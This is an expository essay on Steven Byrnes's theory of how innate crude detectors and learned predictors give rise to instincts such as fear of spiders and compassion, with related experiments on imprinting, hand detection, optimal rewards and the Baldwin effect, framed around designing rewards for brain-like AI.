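Byrnes proposes a way to make this connection in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, with the fear of spiders as an example. He thinks people have an innate spider detector that responds to simple patterns of blobs and movement. A centipede can set it off, and a venomous spider that sits still may not. But people also get nervous when somebody tells them that there is a spider behind them, when there is nothing in view for the detector to respond to. Byrnes explains this in four steps:

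1. A spider scuttles across the floor. The detector, probably in or near the superior colliculus, fires and sets off a jolt of alarm.
2. The same signal turns the person's eyes and attention to the spider, so the cortex is now busy with the spider and things related to it.
3. A learning circuit that Byrnes calls a short-term predictor receives a large number of signals from the cortex. It uses the detector's output as its label, and strengthens its connections from the signals that were active when the detector fired.
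4. Later, somebody mentions a spider. Many of the same signals become active in the cortex, the predictor responds, and its output sets off the alarm without any help from the detector.

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor*, Byrnes calls the predictor's incoming signals the "context", its label the "supervisor" and its result the "output". The supervisor comes from a fixed circuit and the output goes to a fixed circuit, so genes can wire both. The context can arrive in any order and include many irrelevant signals, because the predictor learns which ones are useful, so neither the genes nor a designer has to specify which cells will come to represent spiders.

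Byrnes describes a toy version of the learning in words: find the context signals that tend to fire about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor, and connect those to the output. Leaving out the delay, a standard learning rule does much the same job:

*p* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ + η*a*(*s* − *p*)*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if context signal *i* is active and 0 if it isn't, *w*ᵢ is the strength of its connection, and *p* is the predictor's output. The label *s* is 1 if the crude detector fires and 0 if it doesn't. The number η sets the speed of learning, and *a* is a switch that turns learning on (1) or off (0).

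Suppose the cortex has one signal for spiders and another for the cellar. Both connections start at 0, η is 0.5, and learning is on. Somebody goes down to the cellar six times and meets a spider on every other visit.

| Visit | Spider? | Output *p* | Error *s* − *p* | New weight, "spider" | New weight, "cellar" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | No | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
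| 3 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 4 | No | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 6 | No | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

After the first visit, the predictor gives the cellar and the spider equal weight. The visits without a spider correct this, and with more visits the spider's weight approaches 1 and the cellar's approaches 0. If the alarm goes off whenever the output exceeds 0.4, the cellar alone triggers it on the second visit but no longer does by the sixth. Thinking of a spider would still trigger it then.

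A fixed circuit and a predictor complement each other. In Byrnes's example, a built-in circuit can make a baby flinch at a rapidly growing blob from birth, whereas a predictor generally can't learn to do this until something has hit the baby in the face. But the predictor can learn cues that no ancestor encountered, such as a golfer's warning shout or the low ceiling of a particular cave.

One reader suggested giving the predictor some useful initial connections, so that it could work at birth and still improve. Byrnes doubts that human brains do this, but he mentions a possible case in fruit flies, where some output cells of the mushroom body receive signals that don't seem to have passed through its random wiring. These cells could in principle do a little better than chance before any learning.

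### Why attention and the learning rate matter

Now suppose the person is daydreaming about a concert when a spider appears at the edge of their vision. The detector fires, but the active signal in the cortex is "concert". By the rule above, the weight for "concert" rises from 0 to 0.5 and the weight for "spider" doesn't change. The person would learn to be nervous about concerts. Byrnes thinks involuntary attention prevents this by replacing "concert" with "spider" as the active signal before the predictor learns.

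The predictor also needs to stop learning at times. Suppose the person in the table idly thinks about spiders at a desk. The output is 0.72, but no spider is in view, so the label is 0. If learning were on, the weight would fall to 0.36, and a second idle thought would lower it to 0.18, erasing three-quarters of what the predictor had learned from three real spiders. With *a* set to 0, the thought still produces the alarm but doesn't change the weights. Byrnes proposes that the brain does something like this, with learning on only while a person is attending to what is in front of them.

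Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and the predictors, somewhat less confident about the role of attention, and says he doesn't know how the brain adjusts the learning rate. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay sympathetic to his theory, calls it "far from validated in its details". The essay cites supporting evidence from the fruit fly, which has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. This looks like a set of predictors with a separate supervisor for each, but it doesn't show that crude detectors train a person's fear of spiders.

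### How good does the crude detector have to be?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, has a similar theory called proxy matching. The proxy is the crude detector, which only has to pick out the right learned circuit early in development. The learned circuit then replaces it. Cannell uses this theory to explain imprinting, and proposes that sexual attraction and some other instincts work similarly.

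In Byrnes's basic version, by contrast, the detector can keep correcting the predictor throughout life. In a discussion with Cannell, Byrnes listed two optional additions: the predictor could stop learning after a critical period, and the detector could gradually lose its influence over the reaction. Cannell thought the learned detector had to take over from the crude one, because it should be the better of the two once training is over.

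Cannell also asked whether poor labels can train a good detector, and imagined a set of pictures, 20% of which show cats. Suppose a crude cat detector fires on 80% of the cats and 10% of everything else. In 100 pictures, it labels 16 of the 20 cats and 8 of the other 80 pictures as cats, so a third of its "cat" labels are wrong. If the learner has one signal for cats and one for everything else, slow learning brings each signal's weight close to the average of its labels, which is 0.8 for cats and 0.1 for the rest. Any threshold between these two values separates cats from everything else perfectly, so the learner becomes more accurate than the detector that trained it.

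This works only if the mistakes are scattered. If the 8 false alarms are all the foxes in the collection, and the learner has a signal for foxes, that signal's weight goes to 1. The learner then reacts more strongly to foxes than to cats. Misses can do similar damage. If the crude detector responds only to movement, a learner that can tell sleeping cats from waking ones will learn not to react to sleeping cats.

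A detector that teaches for life will keep passing on its blind spots, even as the learner gets better at drawing distinctions. Stopping early avoids some of this, but it also makes any mistake already made permanent, as when a chick imprints on a screen. Cannell also suggests making the learned detector reject anything unlike its training examples, so that it could ignore a stuffed toy that the crude detector would have accepted.

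### Turner's reply

Turner accepts that imprinting can work like this but denies that it answers the argument about genes and learned concepts. A chick can see its mother, so genes could always target her through the chick's vision. Turner also couldn't think of a crude detector that would reliably detect the thought "somebody is cheating me".

The first point is right about where the process starts but leaves out where it can end. If Byrnes is correct about spiders, the word "spider" and the thought of one come to trigger the alarm, even though no gene could have specified where in the brain they are represented. In that case the detector has done what Turner considered unlikely, though only for a concept with a visible example.

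The second point is harder to answer. Cannell suggests that evolution could reach a concept such as jealousy in stages, linking attraction first and adding cues such as smiles and eye contact later. People sometimes get angry at inanimate objects, and Cannell takes this as a mistake that a crude detector would cause. But a general tendency to get angry when frustrated would produce the same behaviour. Cannell also doesn't specify a detector for cheating. Byrnes has tried to extend the method to other people's feelings, which requires additional mechanisms.

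### Teaching a program to find hands

The best test of the method on a computer is in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012), which describes a program that learned to find hands in video without human labels. Hands are hard to learn about because they are small, constantly change shape and don't stand out from their surroundings, yet infants take an interest in them within months of birth.

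The program's crude detector looks for what the researchers call mover events, in which something moving touches something still and makes it move or change. It divides each frame into small squares and fires when the following happens in one of them:

1. The square stays still for at least two seconds.
2. Motion enters the square and leaves again within a second.
3. The square stays still for another two seconds, but looks different from before.

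A hand that picks up a cup produces this sequence, and so does a ball that knocks something over. The detector needs no information about what hands or objects look like. Ullman and colleagues compared the detector with more general methods of choosing which parts of a video to learn from, taking 2,500 image regions from each method.

| How the program chose regions | Regions that contained a hand |
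| --- | --- |
| Likely to contain some object | 0.2% |
| Visually striking | 0.5% |
| Typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Moving | 16.8% |
| Mover events | 64.7% |

They then trained an ordinary image classifier on the mover events, with nearby regions as counterexamples. At a strict setting, 97% of the regions it selected were hands, although about a third of its training labels had been wrong. It found only 2% of the hands in the videos at that setting. These were mostly hands grasping something, because the crude detector had supplied few examples of other hands.

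The program overcame this limitation in two ways. It followed each detected hand for up to two seconds, so it could also label hand shapes and positions that the mover detector would have missed. It also learned where hands usually are in relation to the face, shoulders and arms. It then used hands it found by position to learn more about how hands look, and hands it found by appearance to learn more about where they can be. After three rounds, the program did nearly as well as one trained on the same videos with human labels.

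The program also learned from mover events to judge where people are looking. People usually look at an object as they take hold of it, so whenever a mover event began, the program stored a picture of the person's face together with the direction from the face to the event. Given a new face, it found the ten most similar stored faces and averaged their directions, giving more weight to the closest matches. Ullman and colleagues trained it on seven people and tested it on an eighth, and repeated this for each of the eight. Its accuracy approached that of two adults who judged the same pictures. The researchers left out the hardest pictures, those in which the program found no face or both adults were wrong by more than 30 degrees.

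The result on gaze partly answers Turner, because the program used a detector for contact between objects to learn about something else, the direction of a person's gaze. But cheating, unlike gaze, often can't be seen. The program also had more built in than the mover detector, including a ready-made face detector and methods for tracking hands and relating them to the body. It learned from about 65 minutes of video, much of it showing people at a table in front of a fixed camera.

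Whether infants learn this way is a separate question. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* reports that nobody has found newborns following another person's gaze. This fits the idea that infants have to learn it, but they may not learn it from mover events. Ullman and colleagues suggest a better test. If infants see enough of an artificial device that moves objects, they should start to expect it to behave like a hand, much as a chick can imprint on a screen.

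### Artificial agents raised like chicks

In the hand experiment, the learner was a classifier that could form the concept once it had suitable examples. Garimella and colleagues tested an excellent teaching signal with a less capable learner. They raised artificial agents in virtual copies of the chicks' chambers, each with a simulated camera and a neural network that started from random weights. A reward replaced the crude detector. It equalled the share of the agent's view that the object filled, so an object covering a quarter of the view gave a reward of 0.25. The simulation supplied this reward, always for the correct object.

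The agents with the simplest networks all learned to approach the object, as the chicks had. But when the familiar and unfamiliar objects appeared against the same background, whether old or new, these agents did no better than chance. They had only ever seen the object against one background, and had apparently learned the two together. The chicks had the same limited experience but still separated the object from its background. The researchers also tried more elaborate networks, but none matched the chicks.

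Pandey and colleagues got better results from networks that learned to see without reward. They recorded 10,000 images from an agent moving around each virtual chamber and trained networks on these images alone. The networks learned to recognise objects from new angles, and those that treated images close together in time as related succeeded and failed much as the chicks did. The two studies are compatible, since one changed the background and the other changed only the angle. To test their networks, Pandey and colleagues also had to train a small classifier on labelled images. In a living chick, the built-in preference would have to replace those labels, so the experiment shows that the networks could form the concept, but not how to attach a response to it.

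One way to prepare a learner is to train it on the kind of activity that animals' eyes produce before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina then, and *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that networks trained on such waves develop the same structure as newborn visual systems. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks have limits too: they recognised objects that had surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects. A better built-in preference wouldn't have helped them with the drawings.

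Some artificial animals develop social preferences with no detector for their own kind. In *Imprinting in Autonomous Artificial Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2023) raised agents together and rewarded them only for curiosity, and the agents imprinted on one another. In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) did much the same with eight artificial fish, four orange and four blue, each raised with its own colour. When the fish had to choose between two groups, they spent an average of 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour.

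Individual fish varied widely around that average, which is a problem for anyone who wants a dependable response. Five spent over 90% of their time with their own colour, but the other three spent only 55% to 63%, even though all eight had the same surroundings during training. The tanks also contained little of interest apart from other fish. If there had been a moving toy in the tank, curiosity might have led the fish to become attached to that instead.

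### Two conditions for a household robot

A robot that must stop for children could start with a crude detector for small, upright, moving shapes, wired directly to its brakes. It would stop for many children on its first day. Its predictor could then learn to stop the robot for a child who is crawling, half hidden by a door, or laughing in the next room.

For this to work, the crude detector has to fire more often for children than for anything else the robot's network can tell apart from them, at least while the predictor is learning. In a house with a lively dog and no children, the robot would learn to stop for the dog. The network also has to represent children separately from their surroundings. If it learns as Garimella's agents did, the robot might stop for the nursery carpet. The designer can reduce the first risk by choosing whom the robot meets during training, and perhaps the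 second by letting the network learn to see before the predictor starts learning.

Both remedies require the designer to know which cable carries the picture. The trash module that has to work in any robot can't use this method, because a crude detector plugged into unlabelled sensor lines would produce meaningless labels.

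## Building in a reward instead of a response

A crude detector can trigger a reaction and help attach it to a learned concept, but the designer must still know which reaction to build in. For singing, that could mean writing out thousands of muscle movements. The designer can instead build in a reward, which defines what counts as good, and let the system learn the behaviour. Byrnes's imaginary bird learns to sing this way. It hatches unable to sing, but with a built-in mechanism for evaluating song.

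Byrnes calls the built-in parts of an animal's reward system innate drives. *Two subsystems* distinguishes them from explicit goals, such as wanting to get out of debt, which come from both drives and learned knowledge. A drive can also work in different bodies. The same song judge could train a bird with an unusually shaped throat, while a fixed list of muscle commands would probably fail. The disadvantage is that the animal starts out incompetent, which matters more for escaping from hawks than for singing.

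Even with a perfect song judge, the reward can be hard to choose. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes imagines a deity who has built the judge and must decide what to reward. The bird has to divide its time between practising and looking for food. Rewarding good songs would make practice least rewarding when the bird needs it most, because a beginner's songs are bad. Rewarding bad songs would get the beginner to practise, but it would also teach the bird to sing badly. One solution is to use separate rewards, one to train the voice and another to influence how the bird spends its day.

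Real songbirds also learn part of the standard they aim for. According to Asterisk's essay on Byrnes's theory, a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times, while dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memorised version. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. So the genes supply a drive to copy a song, but much of the song itself comes from the older bird.

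### The optimal reward problem

Designers usually reward a learner for exactly what they want, such as a won game. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked whether a different reward could produce better results by the designer's own measure. They call this measure fitness, by analogy with evolution, and define the optimal reward as

*r*\* = arg maxᵣ E[*F*(*h*)].

Here *r* is a candidate reward, and *h* is the full history of a learner that learns from *r* over its lifetime in some environment. *F*(*h*) is the designer's score for that history, and E is the average over environments and chance events. In practice, the designer trains many learners on each candidate reward, scores their histories, and keeps the reward whose learners scored best on average.

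The designer's own measure is one of the candidates, so the optimal reward can't do worse on average. It can do far better, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, showed with a simulated bird that looks for worms. The bird lives in three short corridors, joined at one end, with a worm at the far end of one of them. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square. Its fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps, and its reward at each step is

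*r* = *vf* + *w*(1 − 1/*c*).

The signal *f* is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second part therefore rewards novelty, giving nothing for an action repeated straight away and 0.9 times *w* for one repeated after ten steps. The researchers searched for the best values of *v* and *w* and averaged the results over 200 simulated lives.

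| Reward | Weight on eating (*v*) | Weight on novelty (*w*) | Worms eaten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life. It planned as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so it expected worms where it had found them before and got stuck. The best reward weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating, which kept the bird moving systematically through the corridors. Eating still needed some weight, because without it the bird would have had no reason to eat the worms it found.

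The novelty reward partly makes up for the bird's poor memory. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared the bird with an agent that kept track of which corridors it had checked. That agent ate 11.5 worms per 100 steps, and the forgetful bird with the best reward ate 7.5.

In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. The worm could be up to eight steps away. A bird that couldn't plan moved at random, whatever its reward. For a bird that could plan eight steps ahead, rewarding only eating worked as well as any other reward. Between those limits, rewarding novelty helped, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's measure.

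Some designers add hints called shaping rewards, which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the long run. Singh and colleagues point out that the influence of these hints disappears as the learner gains experience. The forgetful bird needs a lasting reward because it needs to explore all its life.

Finding the best reward requires simulating a great many agent lifetimes. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 different rewards. To do the same for a household robot, a designer would need a simulator with realistic children in it and a way to score the robot's behaviour.

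### How learning can guide evolution

Evolution also searches by trying out whole lifetimes. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed that learning can make this search much easier, even though parents don't pass on what they have learned. The idea is known as the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

Their simulated organisms have 20 possible connections in their brains, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns is any use. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms: 1 makes the connection, 0 leaves it out, and ? installs a switch that the organism can set. Each generation has 1,000 organisms. At the start, about half of the genes are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0.

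Each organism has 1,000 trials. It sets its switches at random on each trial and keeps the useful pattern if it finds it. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to 1 + 19*n*/1000, where *n* is the number of trials it has left, so organisms that learn quickly have more offspring. The offspring inherit the original genes, including every ?, and have to learn the settings again.

Without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so evolution gets no sign that it is close. Learning provides that sign. For organisms with no wrong genes, the formula gives these results:

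| Settings left to learning | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average reproductive score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.29 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.87 |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 19.39 |
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 19.96 |
| 0 | No trials needed | 20 |

Only about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes, and the others can never succeed. Those three typically have about 13 switches to set, so one organism succeeds roughly every two generations. After that, selection works quickly, because every additional correct gene makes learning faster. In the simulations, the correct genes spread and the wrong ones died out, whereas evolution alone never solved the same problem.

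However, many of the ? genes remained, leaving some settings to be learned. In the table, reducing the number of learned settings from ten to five more than doubles the reproductive score, but making the last one innate raises it by only 0.2%. An organism with one setting left to learn needs about two trials to get it right, so selection only weakly favours making that setting innate.

Selection for innate behaviour would be stronger if learning had greater disadvantages. The theory of the Baldwin effect covers both the benefits and the disadvantages of learning, but Turney objects in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* that researchers often overlook the disadvantages. A failed trial uses up a thousandth of the life of one of Hinton and Nowlan's organisms, whereas a mouse that fails to run from a hawk can die. We would therefore expect the mouse's escape to become innate, but the location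 of the nearest shelter to remain learned, because it differs from place to place.

The simulation is better evidence for the first half of the Baldwin effect than for the second. In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue that the simulation shows how easily selection favours the ability to learn, but doesn't show learned behaviour becoming genetically fixed. Their criticism is fair if "fixed" means that no switches are left to learning, though many of the individual settings did become innate.

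Midler and Vazquez's networks are a more extreme case. They evolved to learn about ten times faster but had no skill at the start. Each network got 100 rounds of training before the researchers scored it, and the score didn't depend on how early it had learned, so there was little selection pressure for skill before training. Evolution still left traces in the untrained networks. In randomly chosen situations, those evolved to balance a pole pushed in the same direction as fully trained networks more often than chance would predict.

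### Evolving the reward itself

Hinton and Nowlan assume that their simulated organisms can recognise the useful pattern as soon as they find it. In a footnote, Hinton and Nowlan say that this ability has to come before the Baldwin effect, and that some traits that are now innate may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors had to learn to reach. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, likewise argue that learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if the animal has an innate way to evaluate its actions, such as pain. They conclude that this way of evaluating actions must evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

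Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, let evolution produce such a system. Their simulated creatures lived among plants they could eat and predators that could eat them. Each creature inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network, whose weights stayed fixed for life, turned what the creature sensed into a number for how good its situation was. The action network chose the creature's moves and learned from the evaluations. If the number rose after a move, the creature became more likely to repeat it in a similar situation, and if the number fell, less likely.

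Ackley and Littman did not specify that plants were good or predators bad. A creature whose evaluation network scored predators highly would learn to approach them and probably die without offspring, so better evaluations spread. Evolution and learning together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. Ackley and Littman let one successful population run far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out.

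That population also illustrates the point in Hinton and Nowlan's footnote. At first, selection mainly preserved the genes for evaluating plants as good, because the creatures had to learn to approach plants. This inherited goal helped genes for approaching plants from birth to evolve. As those genes became more important, the goal became less necessary, and selection protected the evaluation genes less.

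Recent simulations have examined which rewards evolve and whether they last. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth* (2024), agents inherit slightly altered copies of their parents' reward functions. Too much food stopped the rewards from evolving, and rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food, as we would expect if selection maintains a reward only where it affects survival. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes agents whose changing reward functions let them abandon a harmful behaviour that was rewarded at first. That flexibility would be a drawback for a designer who wants a robot always to stop for children.

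Researchers can also design a drive by studying a particular animal. When a larval zebrafish's head is held still and a moving pattern makes it seem to drift backwards, the fish swims for a while, then gives up because swimming doesn't change what it sees. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, built a drive to reproduce this behaviour in a simulated fish. The fish first learns a model that predicts how its movements change what it sees in normal surroundings. This model then stays fixed, while a second model keeps learning in the new surroundings. The reward depends on how much the two models' predictions differ, compared with how much they differed recently.

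Simple curiosity rewards, which an agent receives for encountering things it can't predict, can keep it occupied with random noise. Keller and colleagues' drive instead produced stable switching between swimming and passivity, and activity in the agent's network captured nearly all the explainable variation in activity recorded from real zebrafish brains. Because they designed the drive with this behaviour in mind, the switching is weak evidence that real fish have the same drive. The match with brain activity is stronger evidence, although a different drive might also produce this match.

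### Marblestone's case for studying drives

Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay, thinks AI researchers have the most to learn from the brain's built-in rewards and other training signals. He divides machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that researchers have largely mastered the first two but have barely explored the third. Animals have many intermediate rewards, including some for play and exploration, which help them learn skills they will need later. A reward for reproduction alone would come too late to teach an animal how to survive.

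As evidence, Byrnes cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the view that much of the brain's evolved detail is in the parts he thinks steer learning. But those parts also control breathing, temperature and reflexes, so the count doesn't show how many of the cell types help produce training signals.

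In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, agents lived with two boxes that stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps and contained food after that. The best reward penalised hungry agents less when they opened a box, so they played at opening boxes while the boxes were still empty. When the food arrived, they could get it immediately, whereas agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn how.

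But intermediate rewards may matter less as learners improve. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that they help only because learners have limits. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes similarly thinks an artificial learner needs a curiosity drive early in training but could probably do without it once it has learned that looking for information is useful. Drives that determine a learner's ultimate goals are different, because even a better learner doesn't discover those goals by observing the world. Marblestone's case is therefore strongest for these drives, such as the ones behind people's concern for each other.

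The usefulness of Byrnes's account of the brain to AI safety also depends on what future AI systems are like. Marblestone accepts that it may have little to offer if language models can become generally intelligent without a brain-like design. Developers of language models also choose training signals, so they could still learn from how the brain produces its own, but they might not need to copy its division into two subsystems.

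### Rewards need a known address too

A drive saves the designer from specifying the right actions, but something still has to compute the reward. The foraging bird's programmers gave it a signal that was 1 whenever it had just eaten. In an animal, the taste of food can play that role, because taste signals arrive at a place that genes can wire to. Picking up trash produces no such signal, so the designer would need a trash detector at a known location, which is what the trash module was already missing.

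Some rewards avoid this problem because they depend only on what happens inside the learner. A designer can compute how novel an action is from a record of past observations and actions, or compute a curiosity reward from the learner's prediction errors, without knowing whether a given cable carries sound or vision. These rewards would therefore work in any robot, but they don't direct it towards anything in particular. Byrnes suggests that a learner with only a curiosity drive might spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people.

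A designer could combine the two kinds of reward, using curiosity to help the robot form a concept of trash and a more specific reward to make it pick trash up. The specific reward would still have to be tied to trash, for example by a crude detector that reads a camera's signal from a cable the designer can identify.

### When the reward is slightly wrong

A learner pursues the reward it has, which may not be what the designer intended. Singh and colleagues found a simple example in a simulated world with food in one corner and water in another. An agent's fitness was the number of steps it spent not hungry during a life of 75,000 steps. Drinking didn't add to its fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, so it had to keep going back for water.

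The researchers tried 3,240 rewards. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward that outperformed the best hunger-only reward included some penalty for thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. When being free of thirst was too rewarding, the agents stayed well watered but didn't eat often enough.

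These agents had successfully learned to collect the reward they were built to seek, so their reward did not reveal the problem. Singh and colleagues could see it because they also counted the steps on which each agent was not hungry, and they could correct it by trying another reward in a new simulated life.

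## Can a fixed circuit respond to another person's feelings?

Genes can build in a reward for eating because taste signals arrive at a predictable place in the brain. But no nerve carries a signal that somebody else is in pain. A man whose friend walks in close to tears receives only light and sound, and he has to use learned concepts to work out that she is unhappy. Most people find such a sight upsetting. If that reaction is innate, a fixed circuit must somehow respond to the kind of learned concept that Turner thinks genes can't locate.

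Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, described the puzzle in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He could easily imagine genes connecting a smell sensor to the neurons that signal reward, but he couldn't see how genes make people care about their social standing, which a large part of the brain has to work out. He considered whether evolution picked out a fixed location in the cortex, but rejected the idea because some children who lose half their brain to surgery still develop all the usual regions in the other half. This is a better argument than the one from blindness because the tissue itself is gone, but it assumes that these patients still care what other people think of them.

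Sutskever knew of no good hypothesis, but Byrnes had published one a year earlier in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* and last revised it in May 2026.

### One encounter, step by step

People use some of the same concepts for their own feelings and other people's, just as the concept of juggling covers both "I am juggling" and "you are juggling". Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to recognise a feeling from a person's own experience, then briefly applies what it has learned to someone else.

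Suppose Tom's friend Zoe comes in, close to tears. Two kinds of earlier learning have prepared him for this. His cortex has formed a concept of distress from signals inside his own body, and has linked it to tears because he has cried himself. He also has a short-term predictor, a learning circuit of the kind in Byrnes's account of the fear of spiders, which has learned which activity in the cortex goes with a built-in signal of displeasure. It learns only while Tom attends to his own bodily state, because the concept and the signal don't reliably match at other times.

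The encounter then takes a second or so:

1. **Detection.** Fixed circuits in Tom's brainstem respond to a face, a walk or a voice. They set off what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex, which earlier versions of his article described as a flag for "thinking of a conspecific", meaning a member of the same species.
2. **A gap in attention.** The reflex turns Tom's eyes and thoughts to Zoe. For a fraction of a second, it also cuts off his attention to his own body.
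3. **Filling the gap.** Normally, Tom's concept of distress has to agree with what his body is doing. Without that constraint, it follows whatever else he is thinking about. He is thinking about Zoe and her tears, so it becomes active.
4. **Readout.** The predictor responds much as it would to Tom's own distress. A gate that opens only during the reflex passes this signal to a fixed circuit, which treats it as Zoe's displeasure.
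5. **Reward or punishment.** Tom likes Zoe, so the circuit makes her displeasure unpleasant for him, and he wants to cheer her up.

As with spiders, the predictor finds the learned concept wherever it forms. Genes don't have to mark the feeling as Zoe's, because its timing shows that it is hers. The same connection carries Tom's own feelings most of the time and another person's during the reflex.

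The predictor must not learn during the gap, just as it must not learn from idle thoughts about spiders. Otherwise, because Tom's own body is not in distress, he would gradually learn that other people's tears mean nothing for him.

Tom also needs to distinguish Zoe's feelings from his own feelings about her. If she were a tyrannical boss, he might tense up at the sight of her even when she was cheerful. Byrnes assigns this reaction to a second predictor, which learns from sights and sounds and doesn't send its output through the gate.

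The mechanism works only for feelings. If Tom imagines that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, his fixed circuits can't use the information, because they have built-in signals for pain and warmth but not for saxophones. Byrnes concludes that innate social reactions can't respond directly to what another person sees or thinks. If so, Turner's example, the thought that somebody is cheating you, has no detector of its own.

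### Compassion, spite and the wish to be admired

Byrnes draws his circuit as a diagram. A simple formula with the same behaviour is

*r* = *g* × *a* × *f* × *p*.

Here *r* is the reward Tom receives, and *g* is 1 during the reflex and 0 otherwise. The number *p* is how pleased the other person seems, from −1 to 1, and *f* runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. The last factor, *a*, is Tom's own momentary arousal, which reflects how much the encounter matters to him.

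If Zoe seems miserable (*p* = −0.8) and Tom fairly likes her (*f* = 0.5), then with *a* at 1 he gets −0.4, an unpleasant feeling that amounts to compassion. If he dislikes her just as much (*f* = −0.5), her misery gives him +0.4, which is spite. If she is a boss he likes, *a* might be 2, and her misery would give him −0.8.

The same circuit also produces the wish to be admired. The reflex fires most often when somebody makes eye contact with Tom, speaks to him or taps him on the shoulder, and that person is usually thinking about him at the time. The pleasure or displeasure he picks up is therefore often about him, so he learns to seek other people's good opinion. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds.

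| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking of you |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Friend** | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to think well of you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

This explanation is simple, but the circuit detects only that Zoe is pleased, not why. If she greets Tom happily because she has just won a prize, he gets the same reward as if she were pleased with him. He has to learn to tell the two cases apart, and how well he does will depend on whom he meets.

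Byrnes uses this dependence to explain why some people crave admiration but show little compassion. Someone who hardly reacts to a voice across the room, but does react to eye contact, will get most of these rewards when they are the centre of attention. He therefore expects people who are hard to arouse, such as thrill-seekers, to care more about status, relative to compassion, than other people do. He hasn't checked this, and he doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

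The friend-or-enemy setting is the least developed part of Byrnes's theory. One reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that people can feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still opposing the soldier's side. Byrnes could answer that the setting changes from moment to moment, but then he would need to explain what changes it. He mostly leaves that to other circuits he hasn't described.

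### What the experiments support

Byrnes is much surer of some parts of the hypothesis than of others.

| Part of the hypothesis | Byrnes's confidence | Experimental support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed detectors for one's own species | "Rock-solid" | Nearly all animals have innate behaviour towards their own kind |
| Predictors that link concepts to fixed signals | "Rock-solid" | Suggestive wiring in fruit flies |
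| Control of attention and learning | Feels "pretty good" about it | Indirect |
| Reading another's feelings during the gap | The same, but newer | He cites no direct test |
| The circuit for compassion, spite and admiration | "Speculative", "oversimplified at best" | Rats help each other, possibly for other reasons |

The best evidence concerns which parts of the rodent brain control social behaviour. Asterisk describes how Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mice meet again. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different set of hypothalamic neurons that combine an internal drive with social contact to control mating. Along with the circuit that makes winning mice more aggressive, these findings give good reason to look for social instincts in the hypothalamus.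 But a mouse can detect company by touch and smell, so none of them shows that a fixed circuit can respond to what another animal feels.

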